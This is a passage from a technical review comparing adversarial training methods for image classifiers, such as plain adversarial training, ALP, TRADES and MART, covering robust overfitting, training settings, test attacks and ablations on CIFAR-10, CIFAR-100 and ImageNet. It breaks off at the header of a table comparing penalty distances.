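Overfitting may partly explain the gain, which seems to contradict the finding of Mosbach and colleagues that ALP adds nothing to plain adversarial training. In PRBench, the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training under PGD was 25.0 points higher on training images than on test images, compared with 8.4 points for ALP. Robust accuracy often falls on test data late in training while it still rises on training data, so a penalty that slows this down will compare well with a baseline trained for too long.

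PRBench's results for five transformer networks, which it trained only with the clean-label version of the penalty, fit this explanation. In four of them, plain adversarial training left a gap of 36 to 52 points between training and test accuracy, and the penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.4 to 5.4 points. In the fifth, DeiT-Tiny, the gap was only 7.3 points and the penalty lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.2 points. Five networks are too few to be conclusive, but stopping plain adversarial training before it overfitted might well have produced much of the same gain.

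## Retrained models: TRADES and plain adversarial training under the same settings

Stronger attacks removed most of the gain that Kannan and colleagues had reported for ALP. TRADES held up much better, and its published CIFAR-10 network still reaches 53.08% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. However, the original TRADES comparison used a weak baseline. When one group trains both methods with similar settings, TRADES leads under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, rather than the nine originally reported, and its clean accuracy is one to three points lower. TRADES does not lead consistently on datasets with more classes.

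### The 2019 comparison

Zhang and colleagues based their main claim on large WideResNets (WRN-34-10) trained on CIFAR-10. The attack used 20 PGD steps of size 0.003, with $\varepsilon = 0.031$.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| Mixed training, following Kurakin and colleagues | 85.25% | 45.89% |
| TRADES, penalty weight 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
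| TRADES, penalty weight 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

With a weight of 6, TRADES had 9.6 points higher robust accuracy than plain adversarial training. Its score did not depend on the attack being short, since 1,000 steps lowered it only to 56.43%. On MNIST, however, TRADES hardly improved on plain adversarial training, scoring 96.07% against 96.01% under 40 steps of PGD, a difference of six images in 10,000.

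The plain network in the table is probably the one that Mądry and colleagues trained for their own paper, since it has the same clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained their own plain network for their tests with transferred attacks, with a clean accuracy of 85.49%. On adversarial inputs generated from an ordinary network, this plain network scored 84.39% and TRADES scored 87.60%.

That 3.2-point lead is weak evidence that the TRADES network is more robust. The network in this test, which used a penalty weight of 1, was already 3.15 points ahead on clean inputs, with an accuracy of 88.64%. Both networks lost about one point on the transferred inputs.

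### Comparing at equal clean accuracy

The same problem affects the main result, where neither penalty weight gives numbers that describe TRADES as a whole. With the lower weight, TRADES is 2.1 points more robust than the same baseline and has higher clean accuracy, while with the higher weight it is 9.6 points more robust but has lower clean accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with a range of penalty weights, and their results show how the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy changes with the weight. The last column gives the robust accuracy gained for each point of clean accuracy lost relative to the row above.

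| Penalty weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gain per clean point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 4.4 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 0.3 |

Clean accuracy falls slightly under small penalties and much more under large ones, so a comparison should either measure both methods' robustness at the same clean accuracy or plot them over a range of settings.

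The 2019 figures allow a rough estimate of TRADES's lead at equal clean accuracy. A straight line between the two TRADES networks would put robust accuracy at 51.8% at the baseline's clean accuracy of 87.30%, a lead of 4.8 points. The real curve probably lies above the line, because robust accuracy rises fastest at low penalty weights. If it bends as much as the ResNet-18 curve, the lead is about 6.7 points. Matching clean accuracy therefore removes between a third and a half of the headline gain. The rest would still be a large improvement if the baseline had been as well trained as TRADES.

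### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that the baseline had been trained for too long. Longer training rarely hurts in ordinary image classification, so practitioners tend to continue until the loss stops falling. But in adversarial training, after a certain point, the adversarial loss rises on the test images while it keeps falling on the training images, which Rice and colleagues called robust overfitting.

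They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tested the network after each epoch with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, after 100 and 150 epochs. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. The peak is slightly above the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had published for TRADES, and the only change to plain adversarial training was to keep an earlier copy of the network.

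TRADES overfits too. Rice and colleagues reran it on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet, and the two methods compare as follows:

| Training method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 55.9% | 49.4% |

TRADES is 0.9 points behind plain adversarial training if both methods stop at their best checkpoint and 0.8 points ahead if neither does. If only TRADES stops early, it appears to be 7.3 points ahead. The original comparison was roughly like this last one, because the published TRADES code stops training one epoch after the learning rate drops, whereas the code of Mądry and colleagues runs for 200 epochs without early stopping.

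Robust overfitting also occurs on datasets other than CIFAR-10. With the same $\varepsilon$, the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training fell from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN and from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet with $\varepsilon = 4/255$, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%, although it varied a great deal over the last few epochs. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the curves smoother, but the networks still overfitted and their peak robust accuracy was lower.

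Rice and colleagues also tried the usual remedies for overfitting, including penalties on the weights, cutting out patches of the training images and blending pairs of images. None of these, used alone, did better than early stopping. Extra unlabelled data could help at selected epochs, but the results varied a lot between epochs. They concluded that early stopping could match the gains from almost all recent improvements on plain adversarial training.

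The evidence for this conclusion has some gaps in the case of TRADES. Rice and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test set instead of a separate validation set, which makes the peaks slightly too high for both methods. They also compared their ten-step result with a published figure from a 20-step attack, and PGD alone cannot establish that the two networks are equally robust. The comparison also leaves out clean accuracy. It still shows that most of the original nine-point gap could have come from the choice of checkpoint.

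### Other differences in training

Early stopping cannot be the whole explanation, because TRADES had used it from the start and still no longer had a clear lead. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, an earlier paper from some of the researchers behind SCORE, went through the code and settings of about twenty adversarial training papers to find out what else differed. The papers used three different values of weight decay, batch sizes from 32 to 256 and anything from 30 to 300 epochs of training. Between TRADES and the plain training of Rice and colleagues, there were three differences apart from the loss:

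| Setting | TRADES | Plain training by Rice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Batch normalisation during the attack | Eval mode | Train mode |
| Starting point of the attack | Small Gaussian noise | Random point anywhere in the permitted range |

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so a higher value keeps the weights smaller. Its effect was much larger than the researchers expected. To measure the effect of single settings, they trained plain networks with 110 epochs, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten steps of PGD. These are the results for WRN-34-10:

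| Change to plain adversarial training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from $1 \times 10^{-4}$ to $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 85.87% → 86.07% | 46.43% → 52.19% |
| Weight decay from $2 \times 10^{-4}$ to $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 86.14% → 86.07% | 48.72% → 52.19% |
| Batch normalisation from train to eval mode | 86.07% → 87.38% | 52.19% → 51.93% |
| Label smoothing from 0 to 0.2 | 86.07% → 86.09% | 52.19% → 53.00% |
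| Optimiser from SGD with momentum to Adam | 86.07% → 81.00% | 52.19% → 46.52% |
| Ending training attacks early, later setting | 86.07% → 88.81% | 52.19% → 49.81% |

Raising the weight decay from the value in the TRADES code to the value Rice and colleagues used adds 3.5 points under AutoAttack but barely changes clean accuracy, so tuning on clean images would miss the gain. A low weight decay also makes the network overfit sooner. To check whether this alone explained the difference in robustness, Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate at epochs 40 and 45, before robust overfitting set in. The networks with low weight decay then matched the others in clean accuracy but were still less robust.

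The batch normalisation mode used during the attack matters less for robustness. In train mode, the network uses the current batch's statistics, and every attack step also updates the running averages used at test time, so those averages include half-finished adversarial inputs. In eval mode, the attack uses the stored averages without changing them. Across six architectures, eval mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by between −0.34 and +0.24 points. The choice of mode can still distort a comparison at equal clean accuracy, since TRADES used eval mode, which favours clean accuracy.

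Pang and colleagues did not vary the starting point of the attack on its own, so its share of the difference is unknown. They estimate that switching between the settings of the TRADES code and those of Rice and colleagues can change robust accuracy by about five points in total. In a concurrent study, Gowal and colleagues examined many of the same settings and, according to Pang and colleagues, also found that such details matter.

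The last row of the table shows that plain adversarial training can also exchange robustness for clean accuracy. Plain training has no penalty weight, but ending each training attack soon after it fools the network has a similar effect to lowering one. On WRN-34-10, doing this raised clean accuracy by 2.7 points and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 2.4. With an earlier setting on ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose by 4.0 points and AutoAttack accuracy fell by 1.9. A single plain network is therefore no more representative than a single TRADES network.

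### Both methods retrained on CIFAR-10

Pang and colleagues then retrained TRADES. They write that raising the weight decay from $2 \times 10^{-4}$ to $5 \times 10^{-4}$ improved its accuracy under AutoAttack by about four points. In their detailed results, the gain ranges from 2.0 to 3.8 points across two WideResNets, both batch normalisation modes and two nearly identical values of $\varepsilon$.

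Their paper lists the plain and TRADES results separately, but several pairs of models share the same architecture, weight decay and batch normalisation mode. All pairs below use $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and the standard ReLU activation. Each cell gives the result for plain adversarial training first, then TRADES.

| Network | Weight decay, mode | Clean accuracy | Ten steps of PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack difference |
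|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | $5 \times 10^{-4}$, train | 82.52% → 80.23% | 53.58% → 53.60% | 48.51% → 48.96% | +0.45 |
| ResNet-18 | $5 \times 10^{-4}$, eval | 83.48% → 81.45% | 53.64% → 53.51% | 48.75% → 49.06% | +0.31 |
| WRN-34-10 | $2 \times 10^{-4}$, train | 86.14% → 84.50% | 52.08% → 54.60% | 48.72% → 50.94% | +2.22 |
| WRN-34-10 | $5 \times 10^{-4}$, train | 86.07% → 84.04% | 56.60% → 57.41% | 52.19% → 53.83% | +1.64 |
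| WRN-34-10 | $5 \times 10^{-4}$, eval | 87.38% → 85.48% | 56.04% → 57.45% | 51.93% → 53.80% | +1.87 |
| WRN-34-20 | $2 \times 10^{-4}$, train | 86.73% → 84.50% | 51.39% → 53.86% | 49.03% → 51.18% | +2.15 |
| WRN-34-20 | $5 \times 10^{-4}$, train | 86.97% → 85.87% | 57.57% → 57.40% | 53.26% → 54.22% | +0.96 |
| WRN-34-20 | $5 \times 10^{-4}$, eval | 87.62% → 86.43% | 57.04% → 57.91% | 53.14% → 54.39% | +1.25 |

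TRADES is more accurate than plain training under AutoAttack in all eight pairs, a better result for TRADES than Rice and colleagues obtained with PGD. Its clean accuracy is 1.1 to 2.3 points lower in every pair. Plain training benefits more from the higher weight decay, so TRADES's lead shrinks when both methods use it. On WRN-34-20, for example, the higher weight decay adds 4.2 points for plain training and 3.0 points for TRADES.

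Even with the same architecture, $\varepsilon$ and test attack, either method can look better if the two are trained with different settings. Suppose one paper trains TRADES on WRN-34-10 with the lower weight decay and eval mode, as its inventors did, and compares it with plain training under the settings of Rice and colleagues. TRADES then scores 51.54% and plain training 52.19%, so the penalty appears to do slight harm. If another paper uses the higher weight decay for TRADES and the lower one for plain training, TRADES appears to be 5.1 points better.

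The eight pairs are not perfectly matched either. Pang and colleagues say the best TRADES networks differ from the original only in their higher weight decay. This implies a penalty weight of 6 and presumably the original schedule of 76 epochs, whereas the plain networks had 110. The two attacks also started from different kinds of noise.

TRADES also has lower clean accuracy, which complicates the comparison. In the sweep by Zhang and colleagues, reducing the penalty weight from 5 to regain two points of clean accuracy lowers robust accuracy by about 0.9 points. If that rate applied here, then at equal clean accuracy TRADES would lead in robust accuracy by 0.6 to 1.0 points on the WideResNets with the higher weight decay and trail by 0.6 to 0.7 points on ResNet-18. This correction is crude because the rate comes from a small network under PGD with different training settings, but it suggests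 that the ResNet-18 results don't favour TRADES.

The published TRADES network may also not be typical. Two groups reran the method with settings close to the original, and both got lower accuracy under attack. Rice and colleagues reached 55.9% under PGD, compared with the published 56.6%. Pang and colleagues reached 51.85% under AutoAttack with the original weight decay, mode and $\varepsilon$, compared with 53.08% for the published network. When they repeated the improved version of TRADES at this $\varepsilon$ with five random seeds, the standard deviation was only 0.24 points, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain their 1.23-point shortfall.

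The published TRADES network's lead depends heavily on which plain network it is compared with. Under AutoAttack, it beat the network of Mądry and colleagues by 9.0 points, but the plain network that Rice and colleagues released scores 53.42%, 0.3 points above TRADES. Rice and colleagues used the larger WRN-34-20 architecture, which added about one point in Pang and colleagues' plain training runs, so on equal architectures TRADES would lead by about 0.7 points.

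### Datasets with more classes

All of these AutoAttack comparisons use CIFAR-10. *Robust Alignment*, a 2026 paper proposing a different training method, includes plain adversarial training and TRADES as baselines on three datasets. Its baselines share one code base. Each result is the average of three runs, and the checkpoint is again chosen by accuracy under ten steps of PGD. The default $\varepsilon$ is 8/255. Each cell again gives plain training first.

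| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | 100 steps of PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% → 79.67% | 50.34% → 51.88% | 46.74% → 47.62% | +0.88 (0.24) |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 87.49% → 85.35% | 54.37% → 56.17% | 50.96% → 51.88% | +0.92 (0.18) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% → 55.39% | 28.71% → 29.28% | 25.02% → 24.51% | −0.51 (0.16) |
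| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 59.95% → 59.51% | 31.21% → 32.34% | 27.27% → 27.71% | +0.44 (0.27) |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32% → 46.75% | 21.52% → 21.52% | 17.07% → 16.60% | −0.47 (0.24) |
| Tiny ImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 47.79% → 51.14% | 23.59% → 24.58% | 20.00% → 20.02% | +0.02 (0.24) |

The standard errors are calculated from the paper's reported spread, assuming it is a standard deviation over the three runs. With so few runs, a difference needs to be roughly three times its standard error to be convincing. Both gains on CIFAR-10 meet this threshold, and the drop on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 barely does. The other three differences could easily be due to the random seeds.

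TRADES thus has a small but fairly reliable lead on the dataset with ten classes and no consistent lead on those with 100 or 200. This pattern would fit the concern that TRADES gives misclassified images a poor target, since networks misclassify many more images when there are more classes. But three datasets are weak evidence, and they also differ in image size and number of training images per class.

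TRADES doesn't always lower clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet with WRN-28-10, it was as robust as plain adversarial training and its clean accuracy was 3.4 points higher, its best result in the comparison. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it gained 0.9 points under AutoAttack but lost 3.3 points of clean accuracy. That is a poor trade-off, as it was when Pang and colleagues retrained the same architecture.

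Some papers combine clean and robust accuracy into a single score, and *Robust Alignment* uses their mean to compare its method with others. By that measure, plain adversarial training would beat TRADES by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and lose by 1.7 on Tiny ImageNet with WRN-28-10, and the two would score the same on CIFAR-100 with WRN-28-10. The mean weights clean and robust accuracy equally, which may not suit a particular use. An operator who expects few attacks, for example, would care more about clean accuracy.

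### The choice of test attack

In *Robust Alignment*, TRADES's lead also depends on the test attack. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, TRADES led by 0.3 points under a ten-step attack and by 1.5 under a 100-step attack, because the additional steps lowered the accuracy of plain training by 1.5 points and that of TRADES by only 0.3. Under AutoAttack, the lead was 0.9 points, so either the ten-step or the 100-step result alone would have misstated the gain.

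In all six rows of the table, TRADES does better relative to plain adversarial training under 100-step PGD than under AutoAttack, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, TRADES leads under PGD but trails under AutoAttack. The difference between attacks is too small to suggest serious gradient masking of the kind found in the logit-based defences, but it is as large as the gap between the two training methods.

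The strength of the attack matters more for MART, which also uses a KL penalty. In the same experiments, MART was 1.2 to 2.7 points ahead of plain training under ten steps of PGD on every dataset and network. Under AutoAttack, it was within about 0.1 points of plain training in four of the six cases, and led by 0.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.1 on Tiny ImageNet, both with WRN-28-10. Most of its apparent gain in robustness therefore came from testing it with too weak an attack. Its clean accuracy was 2.2 to 6.7 points lower than plain training's in all six cases.

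### Variation between runs and code bases

The eight pairs from Pang and colleagues come mostly from single training runs. They repeated only their best version of TRADES on WRN-34-10. Its five runs at 8/255 averaged 53.94% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The leads of 1.6 to 2.2 points on that architecture are far too large to come from random seed variation, unless plain training varies much more than TRADES does. The leads of 1.0 and 1.3 points on WRN-34-20 with the higher weight decay are probably real too.

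The ResNet-18 leads of 0.3 and 0.5 points are less certain. In *Robust Alignment*, individual ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.37 points with plain training and 0.17 with TRADES, so two single runs would typically differ by about 0.4 points even if the methods were equally good. However, TRADES also led in averages over several runs, by 0.88 points in *Robust Alignment* and by 0.75 in the SCORE experiments, which used five runs. TRADES therefore probably has a small advantage on ResNet-18, though its clean accuracy was lower in each of these comparisons.

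Across the 14 matched pairs in the two tables, TRADES's accuracy under AutoAttack minus that of plain adversarial training ranges from −0.5 to +2.2 points. TRADES is ahead in 12 pairs, including all ten on CIFAR-10. If plain training also uses the higher weight decay in Pang and colleagues' comparisons, the largest remaining lead is 1.9 points.

Differences between code bases are as large as this. Plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 48.51% under AutoAttack in Pang and colleagues' train-mode run and 46.74% in *Robust Alignment*, a gap of 1.8 points for nominally the same method. *Robust Alignment* also reports 49.89% for a PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18, trained with plain adversarial training and weight averaging, which replaces the final weights with a running average of the weights from earlier updates. That is higher than the score of any ResNet-18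 trained with TRADES and the standard activation in these two papers, so researchers who copy a baseline from another paper can easily mistake the effect of a better training recipe for that of a better loss.

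## Ablations: which part of the method makes the difference

TRADES and plain adversarial training differ in the label loss, the penalty and the training attack, so TRADES's small lead on CIFAR-10 could come from any of these. ALP adds only a penalty to mixed training, but that penalty both brings the clean and adversarial logits closer together and makes them smaller. Experiments that vary one part at a time reproduce much of ALP's gain without any pairing. Most experiments on TRADES change several parts at once, so they explain less of its lead.

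### Clean images in the training data

On ImageNet, the share of clean images in the training data had a much larger effect than the pair penalty. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) began with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images in each batch, then removed 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and all of the clean images. They trained a ResNet-152 against a 30-step attack towards a random wrong class with $\varepsilon = 16/255$. Under 2,000 steps of targeted PGD, accuracy was 20.9% with all the clean images and 39.2% with none. Adding ALP to the full mixture raised accuracy only to 23.0%.

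A comparison with mixed training alone would therefore have shown a gain of 2.1 percentage points for ALP, although removing the clean images gained 18.3. A method could add 15 points to mixed training and still be 3.3 points behind plain adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues also used mixed training as the baseline for ALP's 24-point gain on ImageNet, so that gain may not mean that ALP is better than plain adversarial training.

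Xie and Yuille traced the problem to batch normalisation. The averages that it stores for use at test time turned out to differ clearly between clean and adversarial images, so mixed training stores a compromise between the two. When Xie and Yuille kept separate statistics for each kind of image and used the adversarial set for every test image, mixed training almost caught up with plain training. They repeated the comparison with weaker training attacks:

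| Steps in training attack | Plain | Mixed | Mixed with ALP | Mixed, separate statistics | Mixed with ALP, separate statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39.2% | 20.9% | 23.0% | 38.3% | 35.3% |
| 20 | 38.2% | 13.6% | 19.2% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 32.8% | 33.9% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 31.2% | 32.9% |

With separate statistics, ALP lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 points in the first row and raised it by 1.1 to 1.7 points in the others, but it remained less robust than plain adversarial training in every row. With the 30-step attack, its clean accuracy was 65.9%, compared with 64.4% for mixed training with separate statistics and 62.3% for plain training. Compared with plain training, ALP therefore had 3.9 points lower robust accuracy and 3.6 points higher clean accuracy, a trade-off some users might accept.

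Training on clean images does not in itself reduce robustness. Xie and Yuille also replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each image. Mixed training then reached 39.0% robust accuracy and 67.5% clean accuracy. This made it about as robust as plain adversarial training with batch normalisation and 5.2 points more accurate on clean images. A new method for ImageNet should probably beat this version of mixed training too.

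The effect also depends on the size of the perturbations. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, Xie and Yuille's networks stayed robust under long attacks even when training included clean images and ordinary batch normalisation. Mosbach and colleagues also found that dropping clean images helped on Tiny ImageNet, but not on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The choice between plain and mixed training as a baseline may therefore decide the result of an ImageNet experiment but matter little on CIFAR-10.

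The choice of test attack could have hidden most of these differences. When Xie and Yuille trained ALP with ten attack steps instead of 30, its accuracy fell from 48.8% to 47.3% under ten steps of PGD, and from 23.0% to 3.3% under 2,000 steps.

### The size of the logits

Kannan and colleagues had suspected that ALP works partly by keeping logits small. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, tested this. They began by expanding the penalty:

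$$\lVert z - z' \rVert^2 = \lVert z \rVert^2 - 2\, z^\top z' + \lVert z' \rVert^2$$

The first and last terms penalise large logits, whether or not the two predictions agree. Only the middle term connects the clean image to its adversarial copy.

They also argued from the direction of the updates. An attack usually lowers the logit of the true class and raises the others. The penalty counters this by raising the true class's logit on the adversarial image, but the label loss on that image already does so more strongly. The penalty's main added effect is on the clean image, where it lowers the true class's logit and raises the others, making the clean prediction less confident.

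Their ResNet-18 experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this account. ALP reduced the variance of the logits on clean test images from 8.31 to 4.02. Summers and Dinneen then kept the adversarial training but replaced the pairing term with a penalty on the squared size of the logits. At its best weight, this penalty recovered slightly more than half of ALP's gain under ten steps of PGD. Adding it to ALP lowered accuracy at every weight they tried, presumably because ALP had already shrunk the logits enough.

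They also separated the effects of pairing and logit size within one loss, using cross-entropy between the clean and adversarial predictions for pairing and a separately weighted penalty for logit size. Under ten steps of PGD, this version was 5.6 points better than adversarial training and 1.9 points better than ALP, so ALP's own gain over adversarial training was 3.7 points. If this is the same gain they had split earlier, about two of those points came from smaller logits and the rest from pairing or from an interaction between the two.

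But much of the gain may come from PGD being a poor attack on networks with small logits. Summers and Dinneen later compared their networks under 1,000 steps of PGD and under the gradient-free SPSA attack. The last row combines their separated penalty with label smoothing and mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | 1,000 steps of PGD | SPSA |
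|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 75.8% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| ALP without clean label loss | 74.0% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Combined method | 68.5% | 51.1% | 47.9% |

On the SPSA test, ALP's lead falls from 3.1 points to 0.7. That test used only 1,000 images, so the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points if the samples were independent, and the lead could be zero. Summers and Dinneen conclude that ALP and their combined method probably mask gradients to some extent, but they believe some of the gain is real. They measured the contribution of logit size only with the ten-step attack, so we can't infer from that measurement how much of the remaining gain comes from smaller logits.

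Summers and Dinneen's baseline was also weak. It reached 46.1% accuracy under ten steps of PGD with $\varepsilon = 0.03$, whereas Pang and colleagues' plain ResNet-18 reached 53.6% with a slightly larger $\varepsilon$. ALP was also well below that, at 49.1%. Summers and Dinneen used a weight decay of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, the low value that hurts plain training, so better settings might have removed some of the gain they set out to explain.

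### Label smoothing

Label smoothing also makes a model less confident, without comparing any images, by replacing the one-hot label with a softer target. In Summers and Dinneen's definition, smoothing of 0.2 gives the true class a target of 0.8 and divides the other 0.2 equally among the wrong classes. The gradient on the adversarial logits is still the prediction minus the target, so training stops raising the true class's probability once it reaches 0.8.

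Label smoothing and TRADES both give the adversarial prediction a soft target, but TRADES takes its target from the clean prediction, so it differs from image to image. If soft targets of any kind help, label smoothing should produce part of TRADES's gain. In the WRN-34-10 runs by Pang and colleagues, label smoothing of 0.2 raised the AutoAttack accuracy of plain adversarial training by 0.8 points without lowering clean accuracy. That is about half of TRADES's lead with the same weight decay and batch normalisation mode. These are single runs, and the two gains may not have the same cause. Still, label smoothing adds almost no computation, so the baseline should include it before anyone attributes TRADES's whole lead to matching the two predictions.

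Label smoothing does not always help. Summers and Dinneen note that Kurakin and colleagues found that it reduced robustness on ImageNet by about one point. Without adversarial training, smoothing mainly makes PGD worse at finding adversarial examples that still exist. A CIFAR-10 network that Summers and Dinneen trained only on clean images with smoothed labels scored 41.7% under ten steps of PGD, 34.4% under 20 and 7.2% under 1,000. The equivalent CIFAR-100 network scored 0.2% under 20 steps. The gain from smoothing with adversarial training is more credible because Pang and colleagues measured it with AutoAttack.

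### Misclassified images and MART

When the model misclassifies a clean image, the TRADES penalty pulls the adversarial prediction towards a wrong answer. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) proposed MART to treat such images differently, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*.

The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes the experiment behind the method. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier against ten-step PGD until it had 87% accuracy on the training data. They then trained again, leaving either the 13% of images it had misclassified or an equally large sample of correctly classified images unaltered while attacking the rest. Leaving the misclassified images unaltered drastically reduced the final robustness, while doing the same with the correctly classified sample had only a slight effect.

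The experiment shows that attacks on difficult images matter more than attacks on easy ones. It does not support using a pair penalty on the difficult images, because plain adversarial training already attacks all of them and trains on each with its correct label.

With $p$ for the clean prediction and $q$ for the adversarial one, MART minimises

$$-\log q_y - \log\left(1 - \max_{k \neq y} q_k\right) + \beta\,(1 - p_y)\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$$

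The first term is the label loss of plain adversarial training. The second, which *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) calls a margin term, lowers the probability of the most likely wrong class. The third is the TRADES penalty multiplied by $1 - p_y$, so it has more weight when the clean prediction gives the true class a low probability. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) sets $\beta$ to 6, following the original paper.

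The two images from the earlier TRADES example illustrate these terms. Class 1 is correct for both. The correctly classified image has $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and $q = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1)$, and the misclassified one has $p = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1)$ and $q = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1)$.

| | Correctly classified | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Label loss on the adversarial image | 0.916 | 1.609 |
| Margin term | 0.693 | 1.204 |
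| Factor $1 - p_y$ | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Weighted penalty with $\beta = 6$ | 0.375 | 0.122 |

The misclassified image has the larger total loss only because of the two terms that use the label. Its penalty is smaller, despite the higher factor, because its clean and adversarial predictions nearly agree. The factor doesn't change the target, so MART gives the most weight to matching the clean prediction when that prediction is least reliable. The label loss on the adversarial copy, which TRADES lacks, is what protects the misclassified image.

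MART therefore adds three things to plain adversarial training: a margin term, a KL penalty and a weighting of that penalty. Comparing complete methods cannot separate their effects, and the measured gain depends on the attack. *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend* (Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2022) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found MART 2.5 points ahead of plain adversarial training under 20-step PGD but only 0.4 ahead under AutoAttack. In similar tests in *PIAT* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the lead fell from 3.4 points to 1.1. The retraining experiments in *Robust Alignment* showed the same pattern.

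MART should have a greater advantage on CIFAR-100, where misclassified images are more common. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.4 points higher than that of plain adversarial training in Dong and colleagues' tests, but 0.1 points lower in He and colleagues' tests. MART's weighting may help on harder datasets, but these results are too inconsistent to show that it does.

### A different target for the match

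Dong and colleagues kept the label loss on the adversarial image and changed the target of the penalty instead. They run the attack in reverse, altering the clean image by up to 4/255 so that the model's loss on the true label falls. The result is an inverse adversarial example, which the model is more likely to classify correctly than the original. If $\check p$ is the prediction for it, the loss is

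$$\mathrm{CE}(y, q) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\check p \,\Vert\, q)$$

with $\lambda = 3.5$ on CIFAR-10. To reduce the cost, the full method computes one alteration per class and applies it to every image in that class. It also adds a term that keeps the network's internal features for the inverse example away from those for the adversarial one. Late in training, it averages the target over successive epochs, so that the target changes more slowly.

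Their ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 include an ablation of these parts:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | 20 steps of PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 83.80% | 51.40% | 47.68% |
| TRADES | 82.45% | 52.21% | 48.88% |
| Inverse target, one alteration per image | 83.97% | 53.98% | 48.33% |
| Inverse target, one alteration per class | 85.19% | 53.56% | 47.63% |
| Per class, with feature term | 85.11% | 54.13% | 48.47% |
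| Per class, with averaged target | 84.85% | 54.29% | 48.83% |
| Per class, with both | 85.01% | 54.63% | 49.11% |

The simplest per-class version is no more robust than plain adversarial training under AutoAttack, although it is 2.2 points ahead under PGD and has 1.4 points more clean accuracy. Adding the averaged target gains 1.2 points under AutoAttack, the largest improvement from any single part of the method.

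The table does not include a network that uses the same label loss and weight with the ordinary clean prediction as its target, so it does not measure how much the inverse example contributes. A variant that needs less computation comes close to this comparison. It matches the adversarial prediction to the ordinary clean prediction for the first 80 of 100 epochs, then computes the inverse examples once and uses their predictions as fixed targets for the rest of training. This variant reached 49.05% under AutoAttack and 84.98% on clean images, nearly identical to the full method. A fixed target late in training may well matter more than an inverse target throughout.

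The case for changing the target is stronger on CIFAR-100, where the full method scored 25.73% under AutoAttack, compared with 23.18% for plain adversarial training and 23.14% for TRADES. Its clean accuracy was also higher than both. We would expect these results if wrong clean predictions were making TRADES less effective. But Dong and colleagues ran the ablation only on CIFAR-10, so the averaged target could be responsible for the gains on CIFAR-100 as well.

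### The form of the penalty

The squared distance between logits rewards small logits, as Summers and Dinneen observed. He and colleagues avoid this by dividing each set of logits by its length before comparing them:

$$(1 - p_y) \left\lVert \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert} - \frac{z'}{\lVert z' \rVert} \right\rVert^2$$

They argue that clean and adversarial images come from different distributions, so training should align the relative sizes of the logits and not their absolute values. The factor $1 - p_y$ is the same as in MART. The table compares the three distances, without this factor, for clean logits of (2, 1, 0):

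| Adversarial logits | Squared distance | KL divergence | Normalised distance |
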